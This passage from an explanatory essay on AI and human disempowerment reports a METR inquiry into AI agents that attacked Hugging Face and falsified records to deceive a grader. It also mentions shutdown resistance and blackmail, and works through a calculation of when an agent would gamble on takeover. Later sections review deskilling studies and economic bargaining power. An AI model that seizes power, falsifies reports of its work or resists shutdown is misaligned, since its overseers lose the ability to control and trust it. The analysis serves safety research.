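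At least 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified records of what an agent had done. These were small trials of a technique, and when agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to deceive the marking program, not people. But such records could also deceive a person who relied on them.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its inquiry. The investigators had six days to study over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, and a commenter on LessWrong complained about the restrictive terms. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the incident may be weak evidence about ordinary products.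 But METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards, and cites an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute.

### How to tell power-seeking from its rivals

Such behaviour may have a more ordinary explanation. The agents may have misunderstood their instructions. They may have been reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Or they may have been playing a role that the situation suggested. Which change would end the behaviour depends on which explanation is correct.

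| Explanation | What should end the behaviour | Shutdown test with maths problems | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Saying plainly what is allowed | Fits well, less so for Grok 4 | Fits badly |
| Reward hacking | A task the agent can pass honestly | Fits | Fits well |
| Role-play | Removing whatever suggests a story | Hard to tell | Fits badly |

Unclear instructions explain most of the resistance to shutdown in the maths test, but they do not explain the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents knew it was out of bounds, though they may have treated assignments they received from one another as instructions. Role-play plausibly explains some of the blackmail. It fits the attack poorly, since the agents spent days on tedious technical work and nothing in METR's account suggests they thought Hugging Face was imaginary.

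Reward hacking fits the attack best, and it is compatible with instrumental convergence. An agent that will do anything for a high score has a use for power, just as the chess robot does. The useful question is whether agents take only the power that helps with their current task or also collect power for later.

Researchers could test this by giving agents tasks that they can complete honestly and leaving extra access within reach. The access should be useless for the current task but valuable for many others, the instructions should clearly forbid taking it, and nothing should suggest that the situation is fictional or a test. An agent that was confused, playing a role or trying to raise its score would have no reason to take the access. If agents still took it across many unrelated tasks, hid this and resisted giving it back, power-seeking would be the best explanation.

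Knowing where the behaviour came from would also help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's own inquiry covered neither question. The first is Thorstad's question about which goals training produces, and developers could begin to answer it with records they already have.

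An agent that behaves well now might try to take power if its chance of success improved. If a successful takeover scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, an agent that expects to score 0.5 under human control should not gamble on a 5% chance of taking over, but with the same goals it should gamble on a 60% chance. While the chance of success is small, an agent that would take power if it could may behave exactly like one that never would.

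## Do people keep their abilities when machines do the thinking?

An AI system that never sought power could still leave people unable to manage without it. Suppose every system does exactly what its users ask, and a junior lawyer has one draft her contracts. The drafts are good, but after five years she has read hundreds of contracts without writing any. When a client asks her whether a clause is safe to sign, she can't tell without asking the system.

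Researchers call the loss of a skill through lack of practice *deskilling*. The lawyer has a worse problem, because she never acquired the skill. Either way, people who lack a skill may not notice the machine's mistakes, and then nothing prompts them to learn it.

### Which losses matter

People have always dropped skills that a tool made unnecessary. Few of us can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone minds. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) concludes, for example, that people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS are no less in control of their lives. In its account, losing a skill disempowers people only when they need that skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them, or act on that judgement.

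Losing a skill can be harmless for one person and serious for another. Drivers don't need to navigate by the stars, but a warship's crew might, since an enemy can jam GPS. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its courses and brought it back in 2015. A country can preserve most skills without teaching them to everyone, as long as enough people have them.

Some abilities can't be left to specialists. Patients have to decide for themselves whether an operation is worth the risk, and voters have to judge whether a minister is lying. Most people can safely lose most of their mental arithmetic, but a shopper should still be able to see that a £400 bill ought to be £40. The worrying losses are those that leave people unable to judge what a machine produces, object to it, or take over when the machine fails.

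### Do experts lose their touch?

The best-known evidence of people losing skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

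*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians get worse without AI after using it. It also notes that, because the researchers did not assign anyone at random, the fall may have been due to differences between the patients in the two periods or to the season.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the before and after figures were about the same. For the six experienced doctors,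 the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

Timing may explain the difference. Budzyń's doctors were still using AI with other patients and may have got used to waiting for it to point things out, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using AI.

Their trial was too small to establish that. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

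### Learning with the answers at hand

Beginners have more to lose, since they have no old skill to return to. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in maths lessons with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version set up to give hints, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%.

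Then the pupils took an exam without AI. According to the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm, but the pupils who used it did no better in the exam than those who had practised without a chatbot, even though they had scored much higher in practice.

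Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. In three experiments with 1,222 Americans, they gave about half the participants, chosen at random, a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. They then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

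| Task | Solved, never had AI | Solved, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. Liu's team excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but those with AI could pass by copying. This removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, leaving more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the team screened everyone before the AI became available, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

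Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of lost persistence, because wrong answers carried no penalty. The increase in skipping was statistically significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second. People may have skipped simply because they were annoyed at losing a helpful tool and their pay did not depend on their answers. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

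In the second experiment, people's later scores varied with how they had used the assistant. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. People who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89%. The assistant can't have made them better at fractions if they didn't use it, so the groups probably differed in ability or effort from the start, even though they had done about equally well on three easy problems beforehand.

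*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied learning at work by having 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, taken without AI, that half scored 4.15 points lower than the others. They also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

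Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. They typically ran into three errors, while those with AI typically ran into one. The four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own methods, so the keenest learners may have asked the best questions.

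People who learn less with AI do not always realise it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the pupils in Bastani's study were too optimistic about what they had learned. The programmers were more realistic. Those who used AI rated their learning lower, and some said they had been "lazy".

### AI that teaches

AI can also help people learn. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 194 Harvard physics students studied surface tension and fluid flow. Each student learned one topic from an AI tutor and the other in a class where students solved problems together and got feedback from an instructor. The students learned more from the tutor, in less time. KQED reports that the researchers had instructed the tutor to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed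 the answer.

Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, although the two hint groups did not differ significantly from each other. In a trial described in Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, an AI system drafted replies to 165 teenagers and a human tutor approved or edited each one, which also improved results. In surgical training, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools four studies with 268 participants and finds a small advantage for AI tutoring, with low certainty.

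| Study | What the AI did | Compared with | Result on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Answered whatever pupils asked | Practice without AI | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Gave hints | Practice without AI | About the same |
| Liu and colleagues | Gave full answers on request | Practice without AI | 6 to 17 points lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote or explained code on request | Work without AI | 4.15 points lower out of 27 |
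| Kestin and colleagues | Encouraged students to try first | A class with an instructor | Higher |
| Pardos and Bhandari | Supplied hints | No help | Higher |

People seem to learn more when they have to take the difficult step themselves than when the AI takes it for them. But none of these trials changed one feature at a time. Bastani's tutor, for example, gave hints, but teachers had also supplied it with correct solutions, while the ordinary chatbot often made mistakes. Harvard students may benefit more from a patient tutor than less motivated pupils would. Kestin compared the AI tutor with a class, so his trial doesn't show that students learned more than they would have from the same materials without AI.

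If the design is what matters, people know how to prevent the harm, but it is hard to get them to choose the better design. In Liu's second experiment, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. A school can insist on a tutor that withholds answers, but an adult with a deadline will probably switch to one that gives them. Companies that sell assistants therefore have a commercial reason to supply answers.

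### Checking what one cannot do

When AI writes code, programmers still have to find the mistakes in it. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the gap between the groups was widest on this skill. A company that gives its trainees AI may end up with senior staff who can't supervise the AI.

People can check many things they couldn't make. A diner who can't cook knows when the soup is too salty, and most people can check a completed sudoku faster than they could solve it. Checking is much harder when mistakes don't show; a patient whose doctor has missed a growth, for example, may feel fine for years.

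Even then, losing the ability to check can be worthwhile. Suppose an AI system misses 10 of every 100 growths and a doctor finds 8 of those 10, so together they miss 2. A new version misses only 2, but by then the doctor has stopped looking, so patients are no better off. If the next version misses only 1, patients are better off than at the start, even though nobody is checking.

If a machine makes m mistakes and people catch a share d of them, m × (1 − d) get through. Here the machine came to make a fifth as many mistakes, but the share that got past the doctor grew fivefold, from 0.2 to 1, so the same number got through. Deskilling does net harm only if it raises that share by a larger factor than the machine's improvement cuts the number of mistakes.

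This reasoning assumes that somebody knows how many mistakes the machine makes. To learn that a system misses one growth in 100, someone has to find the growth it missed. If no doctor can do that, nobody will notice when the system gets worse, as it might when a hospital buys a new camera. It would be harder still to catch a misaligned system that hid its mistakes.

People could use a second machine to check the first, but both may miss the same errors. When METR's investigators used a model to read the Hugging Face transcripts, they had the skill to notice that it tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. People without that skill might have missed this.

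### Handing over judgement

People also ask AI what to believe and how to treat one another. Sharma's team used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users a false picture of reality, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, although that would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

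In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with at least a moderate risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training models to please users might therefore make the problem worse.

Sharma and colleagues usually could not see what happened after a conversation ended, and most of their figures measure the potential for harm. They found evidence of delegation, but it does not show that anyone became worse at judging for themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot how to end a relationship might otherwise have followed equally bad advice from a friend.

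### Is it worth doing one's own thinking?

Even if people never needed these abilities again, they might lose something by not using them. The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that achievements are valuable partly because they are difficult, and that people must bring them about through their own competence. If a man's phone fills in his crossword, the puzzle is finished but he has achieved nothing. Similarly, a machine can't understand a theorem for anyone.

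But difficulty alone does not make an activity worth keeping. Washing clothes by hand is hard, and few people with washing machines miss it. Defenders of AI can argue that the same will happen with thinking, and that people freed from tedious problems will take on harder and better ones.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits imagined a utopia in which machines meet every need. He argued that people there would spend their time on games, which he defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Chess gives his view some support, since people still play it, study it and care who wins, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found that professional Go players made better and more original moves after programs had surpassed the best humans.

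But Suits also imagined his utopia collapsing, because some people would want their work to be needed and would be miserable when they learned it was only a game. A scientist who spends ten years looking for a cure wants sick people to get better. If a machine found the cure long ago, her work may be as difficult as before, but it no longer helps anyone. A harder pursuit can replace the achievement she has lost and still not be useful to anyone.

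People must also be able to take up the harder pursuits. Liu and colleagues point out that children who never master fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions. If people also become quicker to give up, they may not get far with anything harder. Chess players have a strong reason to learn because tournaments ban computers, but most workplaces have no such rule.

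### What would show a reversal

Nobody yet has the evidence to say whether AI is weakening people's abilities on a large scale. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that records of AI use at work cover millions of people but mostly show them using skills they already have, while experiments measure learning only in small groups.

The longest record so far comes from Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025 and looks for a pattern in their practice that suggests they used AI. Ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly, but the same was not true of users linked to two elite contests that ban AI. The contests may admit only people who use AI to learn, or the ban may give people a reason to use it that way. The study did not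 control who used AI, so it can't show whether AI use slowed improvement or slow improvement led people to use AI.

Longer studies would also need to measure any new skills people gain, since old skills would decline even if people were replacing them with better ones.

| What researchers would measure | If people are only changing skills | If there is a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Old skills without AI | Many decline | Many decline |
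| Mistakes that get past both machine and people | Become rarer | Become more common |
| Work during an AI outage | Recovers after some practice | Stays poor, because too few people can teach the skill |
| Difficult work that people do themselves | Increases or changes | Declines |

Researchers could measure the second row by planting mistakes and counting how many of them people catch. Airports already test their staff this way, by projecting fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens. For the first and third rows, researchers could choose at random which schools or hospitals adopt AI first and follow the people there for years. They could also compare people who trained before AI arrived with people who never worked without it.

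Keeping a comparison group away from AI would be difficult. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and 25% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Withdrawing AI from everyone for short periods would be easier. A hospital that turned off its AI system one day a week could track how well its doctors worked without it, and the doctors would get some practice.

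## Do people keep their bargaining power when machines supply the intelligence?

Doctors could keep all their skills and still lose bargaining power. If a machine reads scans as well as they do and costs a few pence per scan, the hospital no longer needs them for that work, and threatening to resign won't get them a pay rise.

Employers need people's work, and governments need their taxes, their service as officials and soldiers, and at least their grudging consent. People have bargaining power because they can ask for something in return. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power. Machines that obeyed every order would have stormed the Russian parliament, but the special forces refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

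People have bargaining power when others need something from them and they can withhold it. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers, but those workers had very little power because their owners used violence to stop them from leaving or refusing to work. AI threatens the first condition, and it could threaten the second if governments use it for surveillance.

### The economy, culture and the state

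*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to take it. In its account, institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. The second protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

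In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received roughly 60% of national income for over a century. Companies grow and ship coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. If machines did the work, companies would serve whichever customers still had money. A company that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to faster rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, so employers would need the machines even more.

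In a mild case, people could live better than they do now but control a shrinking share of the economy. In a severe case, AI companies could outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that killed everyone who held it would die out too. AI systems that write and recommend ideas could keep such a belief going without believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing went into the training data of later models, and users could then get similar behaviour from other companies' models with a few lines of text. But Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it fascinating.

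The state needs people in three ways. It taxes their earnings, which gives it a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It recruits its police and soldiers from among them, so it can't treat the population too badly without risking mutiny. It also relies on officials and judges, who can use their discretion when a law would produce an absurd or cruel result. If AI systems generated the revenue and did the work of police, soldiers, officials and judges, people might still vote, but a government that ignored the result would have less to fear.

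### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people use one institution to protect themselves from another, they only move the problem. If voters made the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, the state would no longer need its citizens' taxes, while they would depend on it for their income. A state that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to keep the rules loose, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

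The tobacco example also shows that people can defeat a rich industry. Doctors, courts and voters eventually cut smoking from about 42% of American adults in 1965 to fewer than 12% now, but it took decades, and millions of smokers died in the meantime. The people who won also had incomes, votes and jobs that mattered, which they would be losing if machines supplied the intelligence.

Horkheimer and Adorno noticed that new machinery strengthens whoever controls it, but they did not explain well why nobody would correct the damage. The main contribution Kulveit's team make to the question of reversals is their explanation that the people who want a correction gradually lose the means to demand one.

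They do not show how likely this is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that their account, like a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, assumes uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled when machines could do nine-tenths of the tasks in a power station, the people who did the last tenth could have strong bargaining power. Workers who saw their jobs disappearing might also vote to halt progress while their votes still counted.

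### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They compare AI with oil, which can make a government rich without making its people productive. Frankel explains in *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?* that a government that controls oil or minerals does not need to raise taxes, and so does not need to foster democracy. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to stop investing in people for the same reason. They think the effect will be stronger than with oil, because AI does not run out and could replace the soldiers and officials that oil states still employ.

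But oil states have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think that autocrats with oil share the money when they fear a revolt, and Oman's rulers had faced a long rebellion. If so, Omanis did well because they had some bargaining power left. Drago and Laine doubt that a revolt would frighten a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

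Norway is the best counterexample. It has remained a democracy, and its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Even that view may overstate the harm oil does. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that oil and minerals may harm democracy only in certain places or periods, such as after the price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while resources helped make them rich, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

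So a government with a large income that does not depend on its people's work can still serve them, especially if it was democratic before it had that income, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and it still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and pay taxes. No oil state has ever been able to do without its people, so we cannot learn from them how a state that could would behave.

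### What happens to wages

Suppose a machine can do an hour's worth of a person's bookkeeping equally well for $4 of computing. An employer who doesn't mind whether a person or a machine does the work won't pay a person more than $4 an hour. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the most a person can earn from the job falls to 40 cents an hour, even though a company that still spends $4,000 a day now gets 10,000 hours' worth of bookkeeping instead of 1,000.

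The bookkeeper would be no worse off if everything else became ten times cheaper too, but her rent probably wouldn't fall that far, because cheaper computing does not create more land. She could look for work that machines do less cheaply, if there is any.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where this process could end. His model makes three main assumptions:

- With enough computing, machines can do all valuable work, including physical work and work that now calls for a human touch.
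- The supply of computing grows without limit.
- Markets are competitive, so workers and the owners of computers earn what they add to output.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without it, and supplementary otherwise. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality may not be. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because they do it so cheaply that a machine isn't worth using.

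In the simplest case, where machines do some of every kind of work, output ends up as A × (Q + H). Q is the amount of computing, H is the computing it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Total wages are A × H, which stops growing while Q keeps rising, so labour's share of income, H/(Q + H), falls towards zero. The table sets H at 100 and A at 1 for illustration.

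| Computing Q | Output | Total wages | Labour's share | Output lost if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

Wages are the same in every row, but a strike that would cripple the economy in the first row would barely affect it in the last. Restrepo similarly writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas "in the AGI world, we would not be missed".

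He also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small group of typical workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what people produced before AGI. If that were more than they add to the wider economy, moving them would raise total output. A competitive economy has no such gains left to make, so the workers must already add, and earn, at least as much where they are. The bookkeeper's ceiling could fall from $4 to 40 cents during the transition, but in this model such falls eventually stop because the value of computing settles above zero.

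The proof is about workers as a whole, so the bookkeeper could still lose out. Pay in a trade can drop suddenly when machines become able to do its last remaining task. The proof also assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, AI companies might outbid the group in the zone for them. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, and that "we" own the land too, but a tenant who owns no land would not share in those rents.

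Other economists reach different results by changing the first assumption. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but collapse if machines can do everything. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, finds that labour keeps a positive share of income if some essential physical work stays too expensive to automate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still be needed because somebody has to check what the machines produce. This depends on people keeping the skills to do the checking.

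None of these models shows which tasks machines will be able to do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that nobody should take high wages for granted, because before industrialisation land was the scarce resource and growing populations kept pay near subsistence. Industry then made labour scarce, and average returns to labour rose to about 20 times what people need to survive. If machines can do the same work as people, labour may not stay scarce.

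### What might protect people

Economists often answer fears about machines by pointing to comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write 10 contracts or 100 letters in an hour, and a person can write 1 contract or 50 letters. The machine is faster at both, but its lead is smaller with letters, so the person should write letters. If the machine costs $1 an hour, a contract is worth 10 cents and a letter 1 cent. The person can earn 50 cents an hour writing letters, compared with 10 cents writing contracts.

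This is a good reason to expect that people will still have work worth paying for, but it doesn't show that they can live on the pay. Restrepo adds that once there are enough machines, they will write letters as well as contracts, and the cost of a machine-written letter will limit what a person can charge for one.

People may also want some services from a person, however good the machines are. A grieving family, for example, may not want a machine to conduct the funeral. If the owners of machines always spent 5% of their income on such services, labour's share could not fall below 5%, and total wages would rise with output. Restrepo rules this out by assuming that enough computing can make up for the absence of a person, which seems more plausible for a diagnosis than for a funeral.

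Drago and Laine accept that parents will want human teachers but ask who will pay for the schools. Demand for human service helps workers only while the people who want it have money. Even then, it is a better source of income than of bargaining power, because if every waiter resigned, the owners of the machines would be inconvenienced but their power stations would keep running.

Owning the machines would solve the income problem more directly. A 3% return on Norway's oil fund would be about $9,000 a year for each Norwegian, whether or not they worked. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns similarly. But most shares now belong to a wealthy minority. Ownership can also become a weaker source of power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still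 lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders also depend on the state, because they need courts to protect their property.

Political rights may be the best protection, because they do not depend on anyone's usefulness. Few pensioners work, yet they vote, and governments spend heavily on them. People with severe disabilities have rights too. These examples count against the idea that states look after only those who bring in revenue.

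Pensioners keep their rights after they stop working, but they live among working people who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and many soldiers and judges have retired parents. We do not know whether rights would last if hardly anyone's cooperation mattered. Rights are most secure while elections, courts and armies still depend on people, so it would be sensible to strengthen those rights before machines take over that work, as Norway had built its democracy before it found oil.

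### Jobs in 2026

The evidence so far does not show that workers in general are losing their jobs to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at the companies studied rose by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%.

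Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (89 is 19% less than 110). The gap was 15% a year earlier, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to do tasks for them than to help them work.

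The researchers say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that the gap is smaller in national surveys. But the pattern persists when the researchers leave out technology companies or control for remote work. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

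Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in a national household survey for June, July and August 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result did not change when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. The Greek news site Reporter.gr gives the paper's unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 as 7.3%, higher than the previous summer but within the normal range.

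Both studies could be right. The payroll study measures which jobs young people have, while Fairlie and Wu measure whether those who want work have any. If a graduate cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a physiotherapist's assistant, employment is lower in an exposed occupation but unemployment is no higher. A household survey may also include too few recent graduates to reveal a small effect.

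Recent graduates face a weak job market. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) gives their unemployment rate in June as 5.7%, compared with 4.1% for all workers. But AI may not be the cause. In OPB's version of the same story, the economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work is the reason. Fairlie and Wu also find some link between graduate unemployment and jobs that people can do remotely. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees, even though those without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

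According to Employ America, only 3.7% of American companies told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI, so AI is unlikely to explain much of what happened before then. Use has spread since, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that nearly half of workers use it. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the widening gap since 2025 than of the earlier decline.

Drago and Laine predict in *The Intelligence Curse* that companies will first stop hiring beginners and then lay off more senior staff in waves. The payroll figures fit the first stage, and there is no sign yet of the second. If workers in exposed occupations had lost much of their bargaining power, their base pay might have fallen relative to that of other workers, but it has not. Employers may, however, find it easier to hire fewer people than to cut current employees' pay.

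### Which measures would give warning

Wages could be a misleading guide to people's bargaining power. In a simple projection by Kulveit and colleagues, based on simulations by Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while as machines make people more productive, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. A country that waited for wages to fall might have little time to respond. Living standards would be an even worse guide, since people could live comfortably without any say, as citizens of some oil states do.

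Other measures could give an earlier warning, though each could also have a harmless explanation.

| What to measure | Warning sign | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring in exposed jobs | The decline spreads from beginners to experienced staff | Remote work or a recession |
| Labour's share of national income | It falls far below 60% and keeps falling | A temporary boom in profits |
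| Sources of state revenue | Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on pay | The government has cut income tax |
| Spending on schools | It falls while the state gets richer | There are fewer children |
| Results of strikes | Employers stop making concessions | Unions have chosen weak causes |
| Police and armed forces | Machines replace people who could refuse an order | The machines only defend against missiles |

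Kulveit and colleagues would also track how many major business decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow. They admit nobody knows when people's loss of influence becomes critical.

State revenue is one of the easiest measures of people's bargaining power to track, because governments already publish the figures. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, whereas oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies supplied three-quarters of a democracy's revenue, its government would have much less reason to care whether citizens could find work.

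The last row of the table matters most for whether people could still reverse the change. A country could automate much of its economy, regret it, and elect a government that promised to undo it. The old government would have to leave office if its police and soldiers refused to keep it there, but it might be able to stay if machines had replaced them and a few officials could direct those machines.

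## Does the power that intelligence gives outrun the ability to manage it?

A country could still be in danger from what its scientists discover even if it kept people in its army, kept its doctors in practice and built only obedient machines. People have had decades to repair the ozone layer, but they would not have that long if a discovery let a small group or a frightened government kill a large part of humanity in a week.

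### Is it easier to harm than to help?

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people cleverer is dangerous unless they also become better people. Their argument has five steps:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people, and cleverer people would speed it up.
3. In a population of billions, a few people will want to do such harm.
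4. Nobody yet knows how to improve people's morals enough to prevent this.
5. Until somebody does, faster progress is in one respect a change for the worse.

Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes a warning that cognitive enhancement "by traditional means alone" may soon let one person end all life on Earth.

To support the first step, they pointed out that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in 2007, most of them within minutes, and that hardly anyone gets the chance to save 32 lives so fast. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris (2010) called the claim "manifestly absurd". In December 2009, a passenger on a flight to Detroit overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb and probably saved all 290 people on board. Vaccines save millions of lives, and each dose takes seconds to give.

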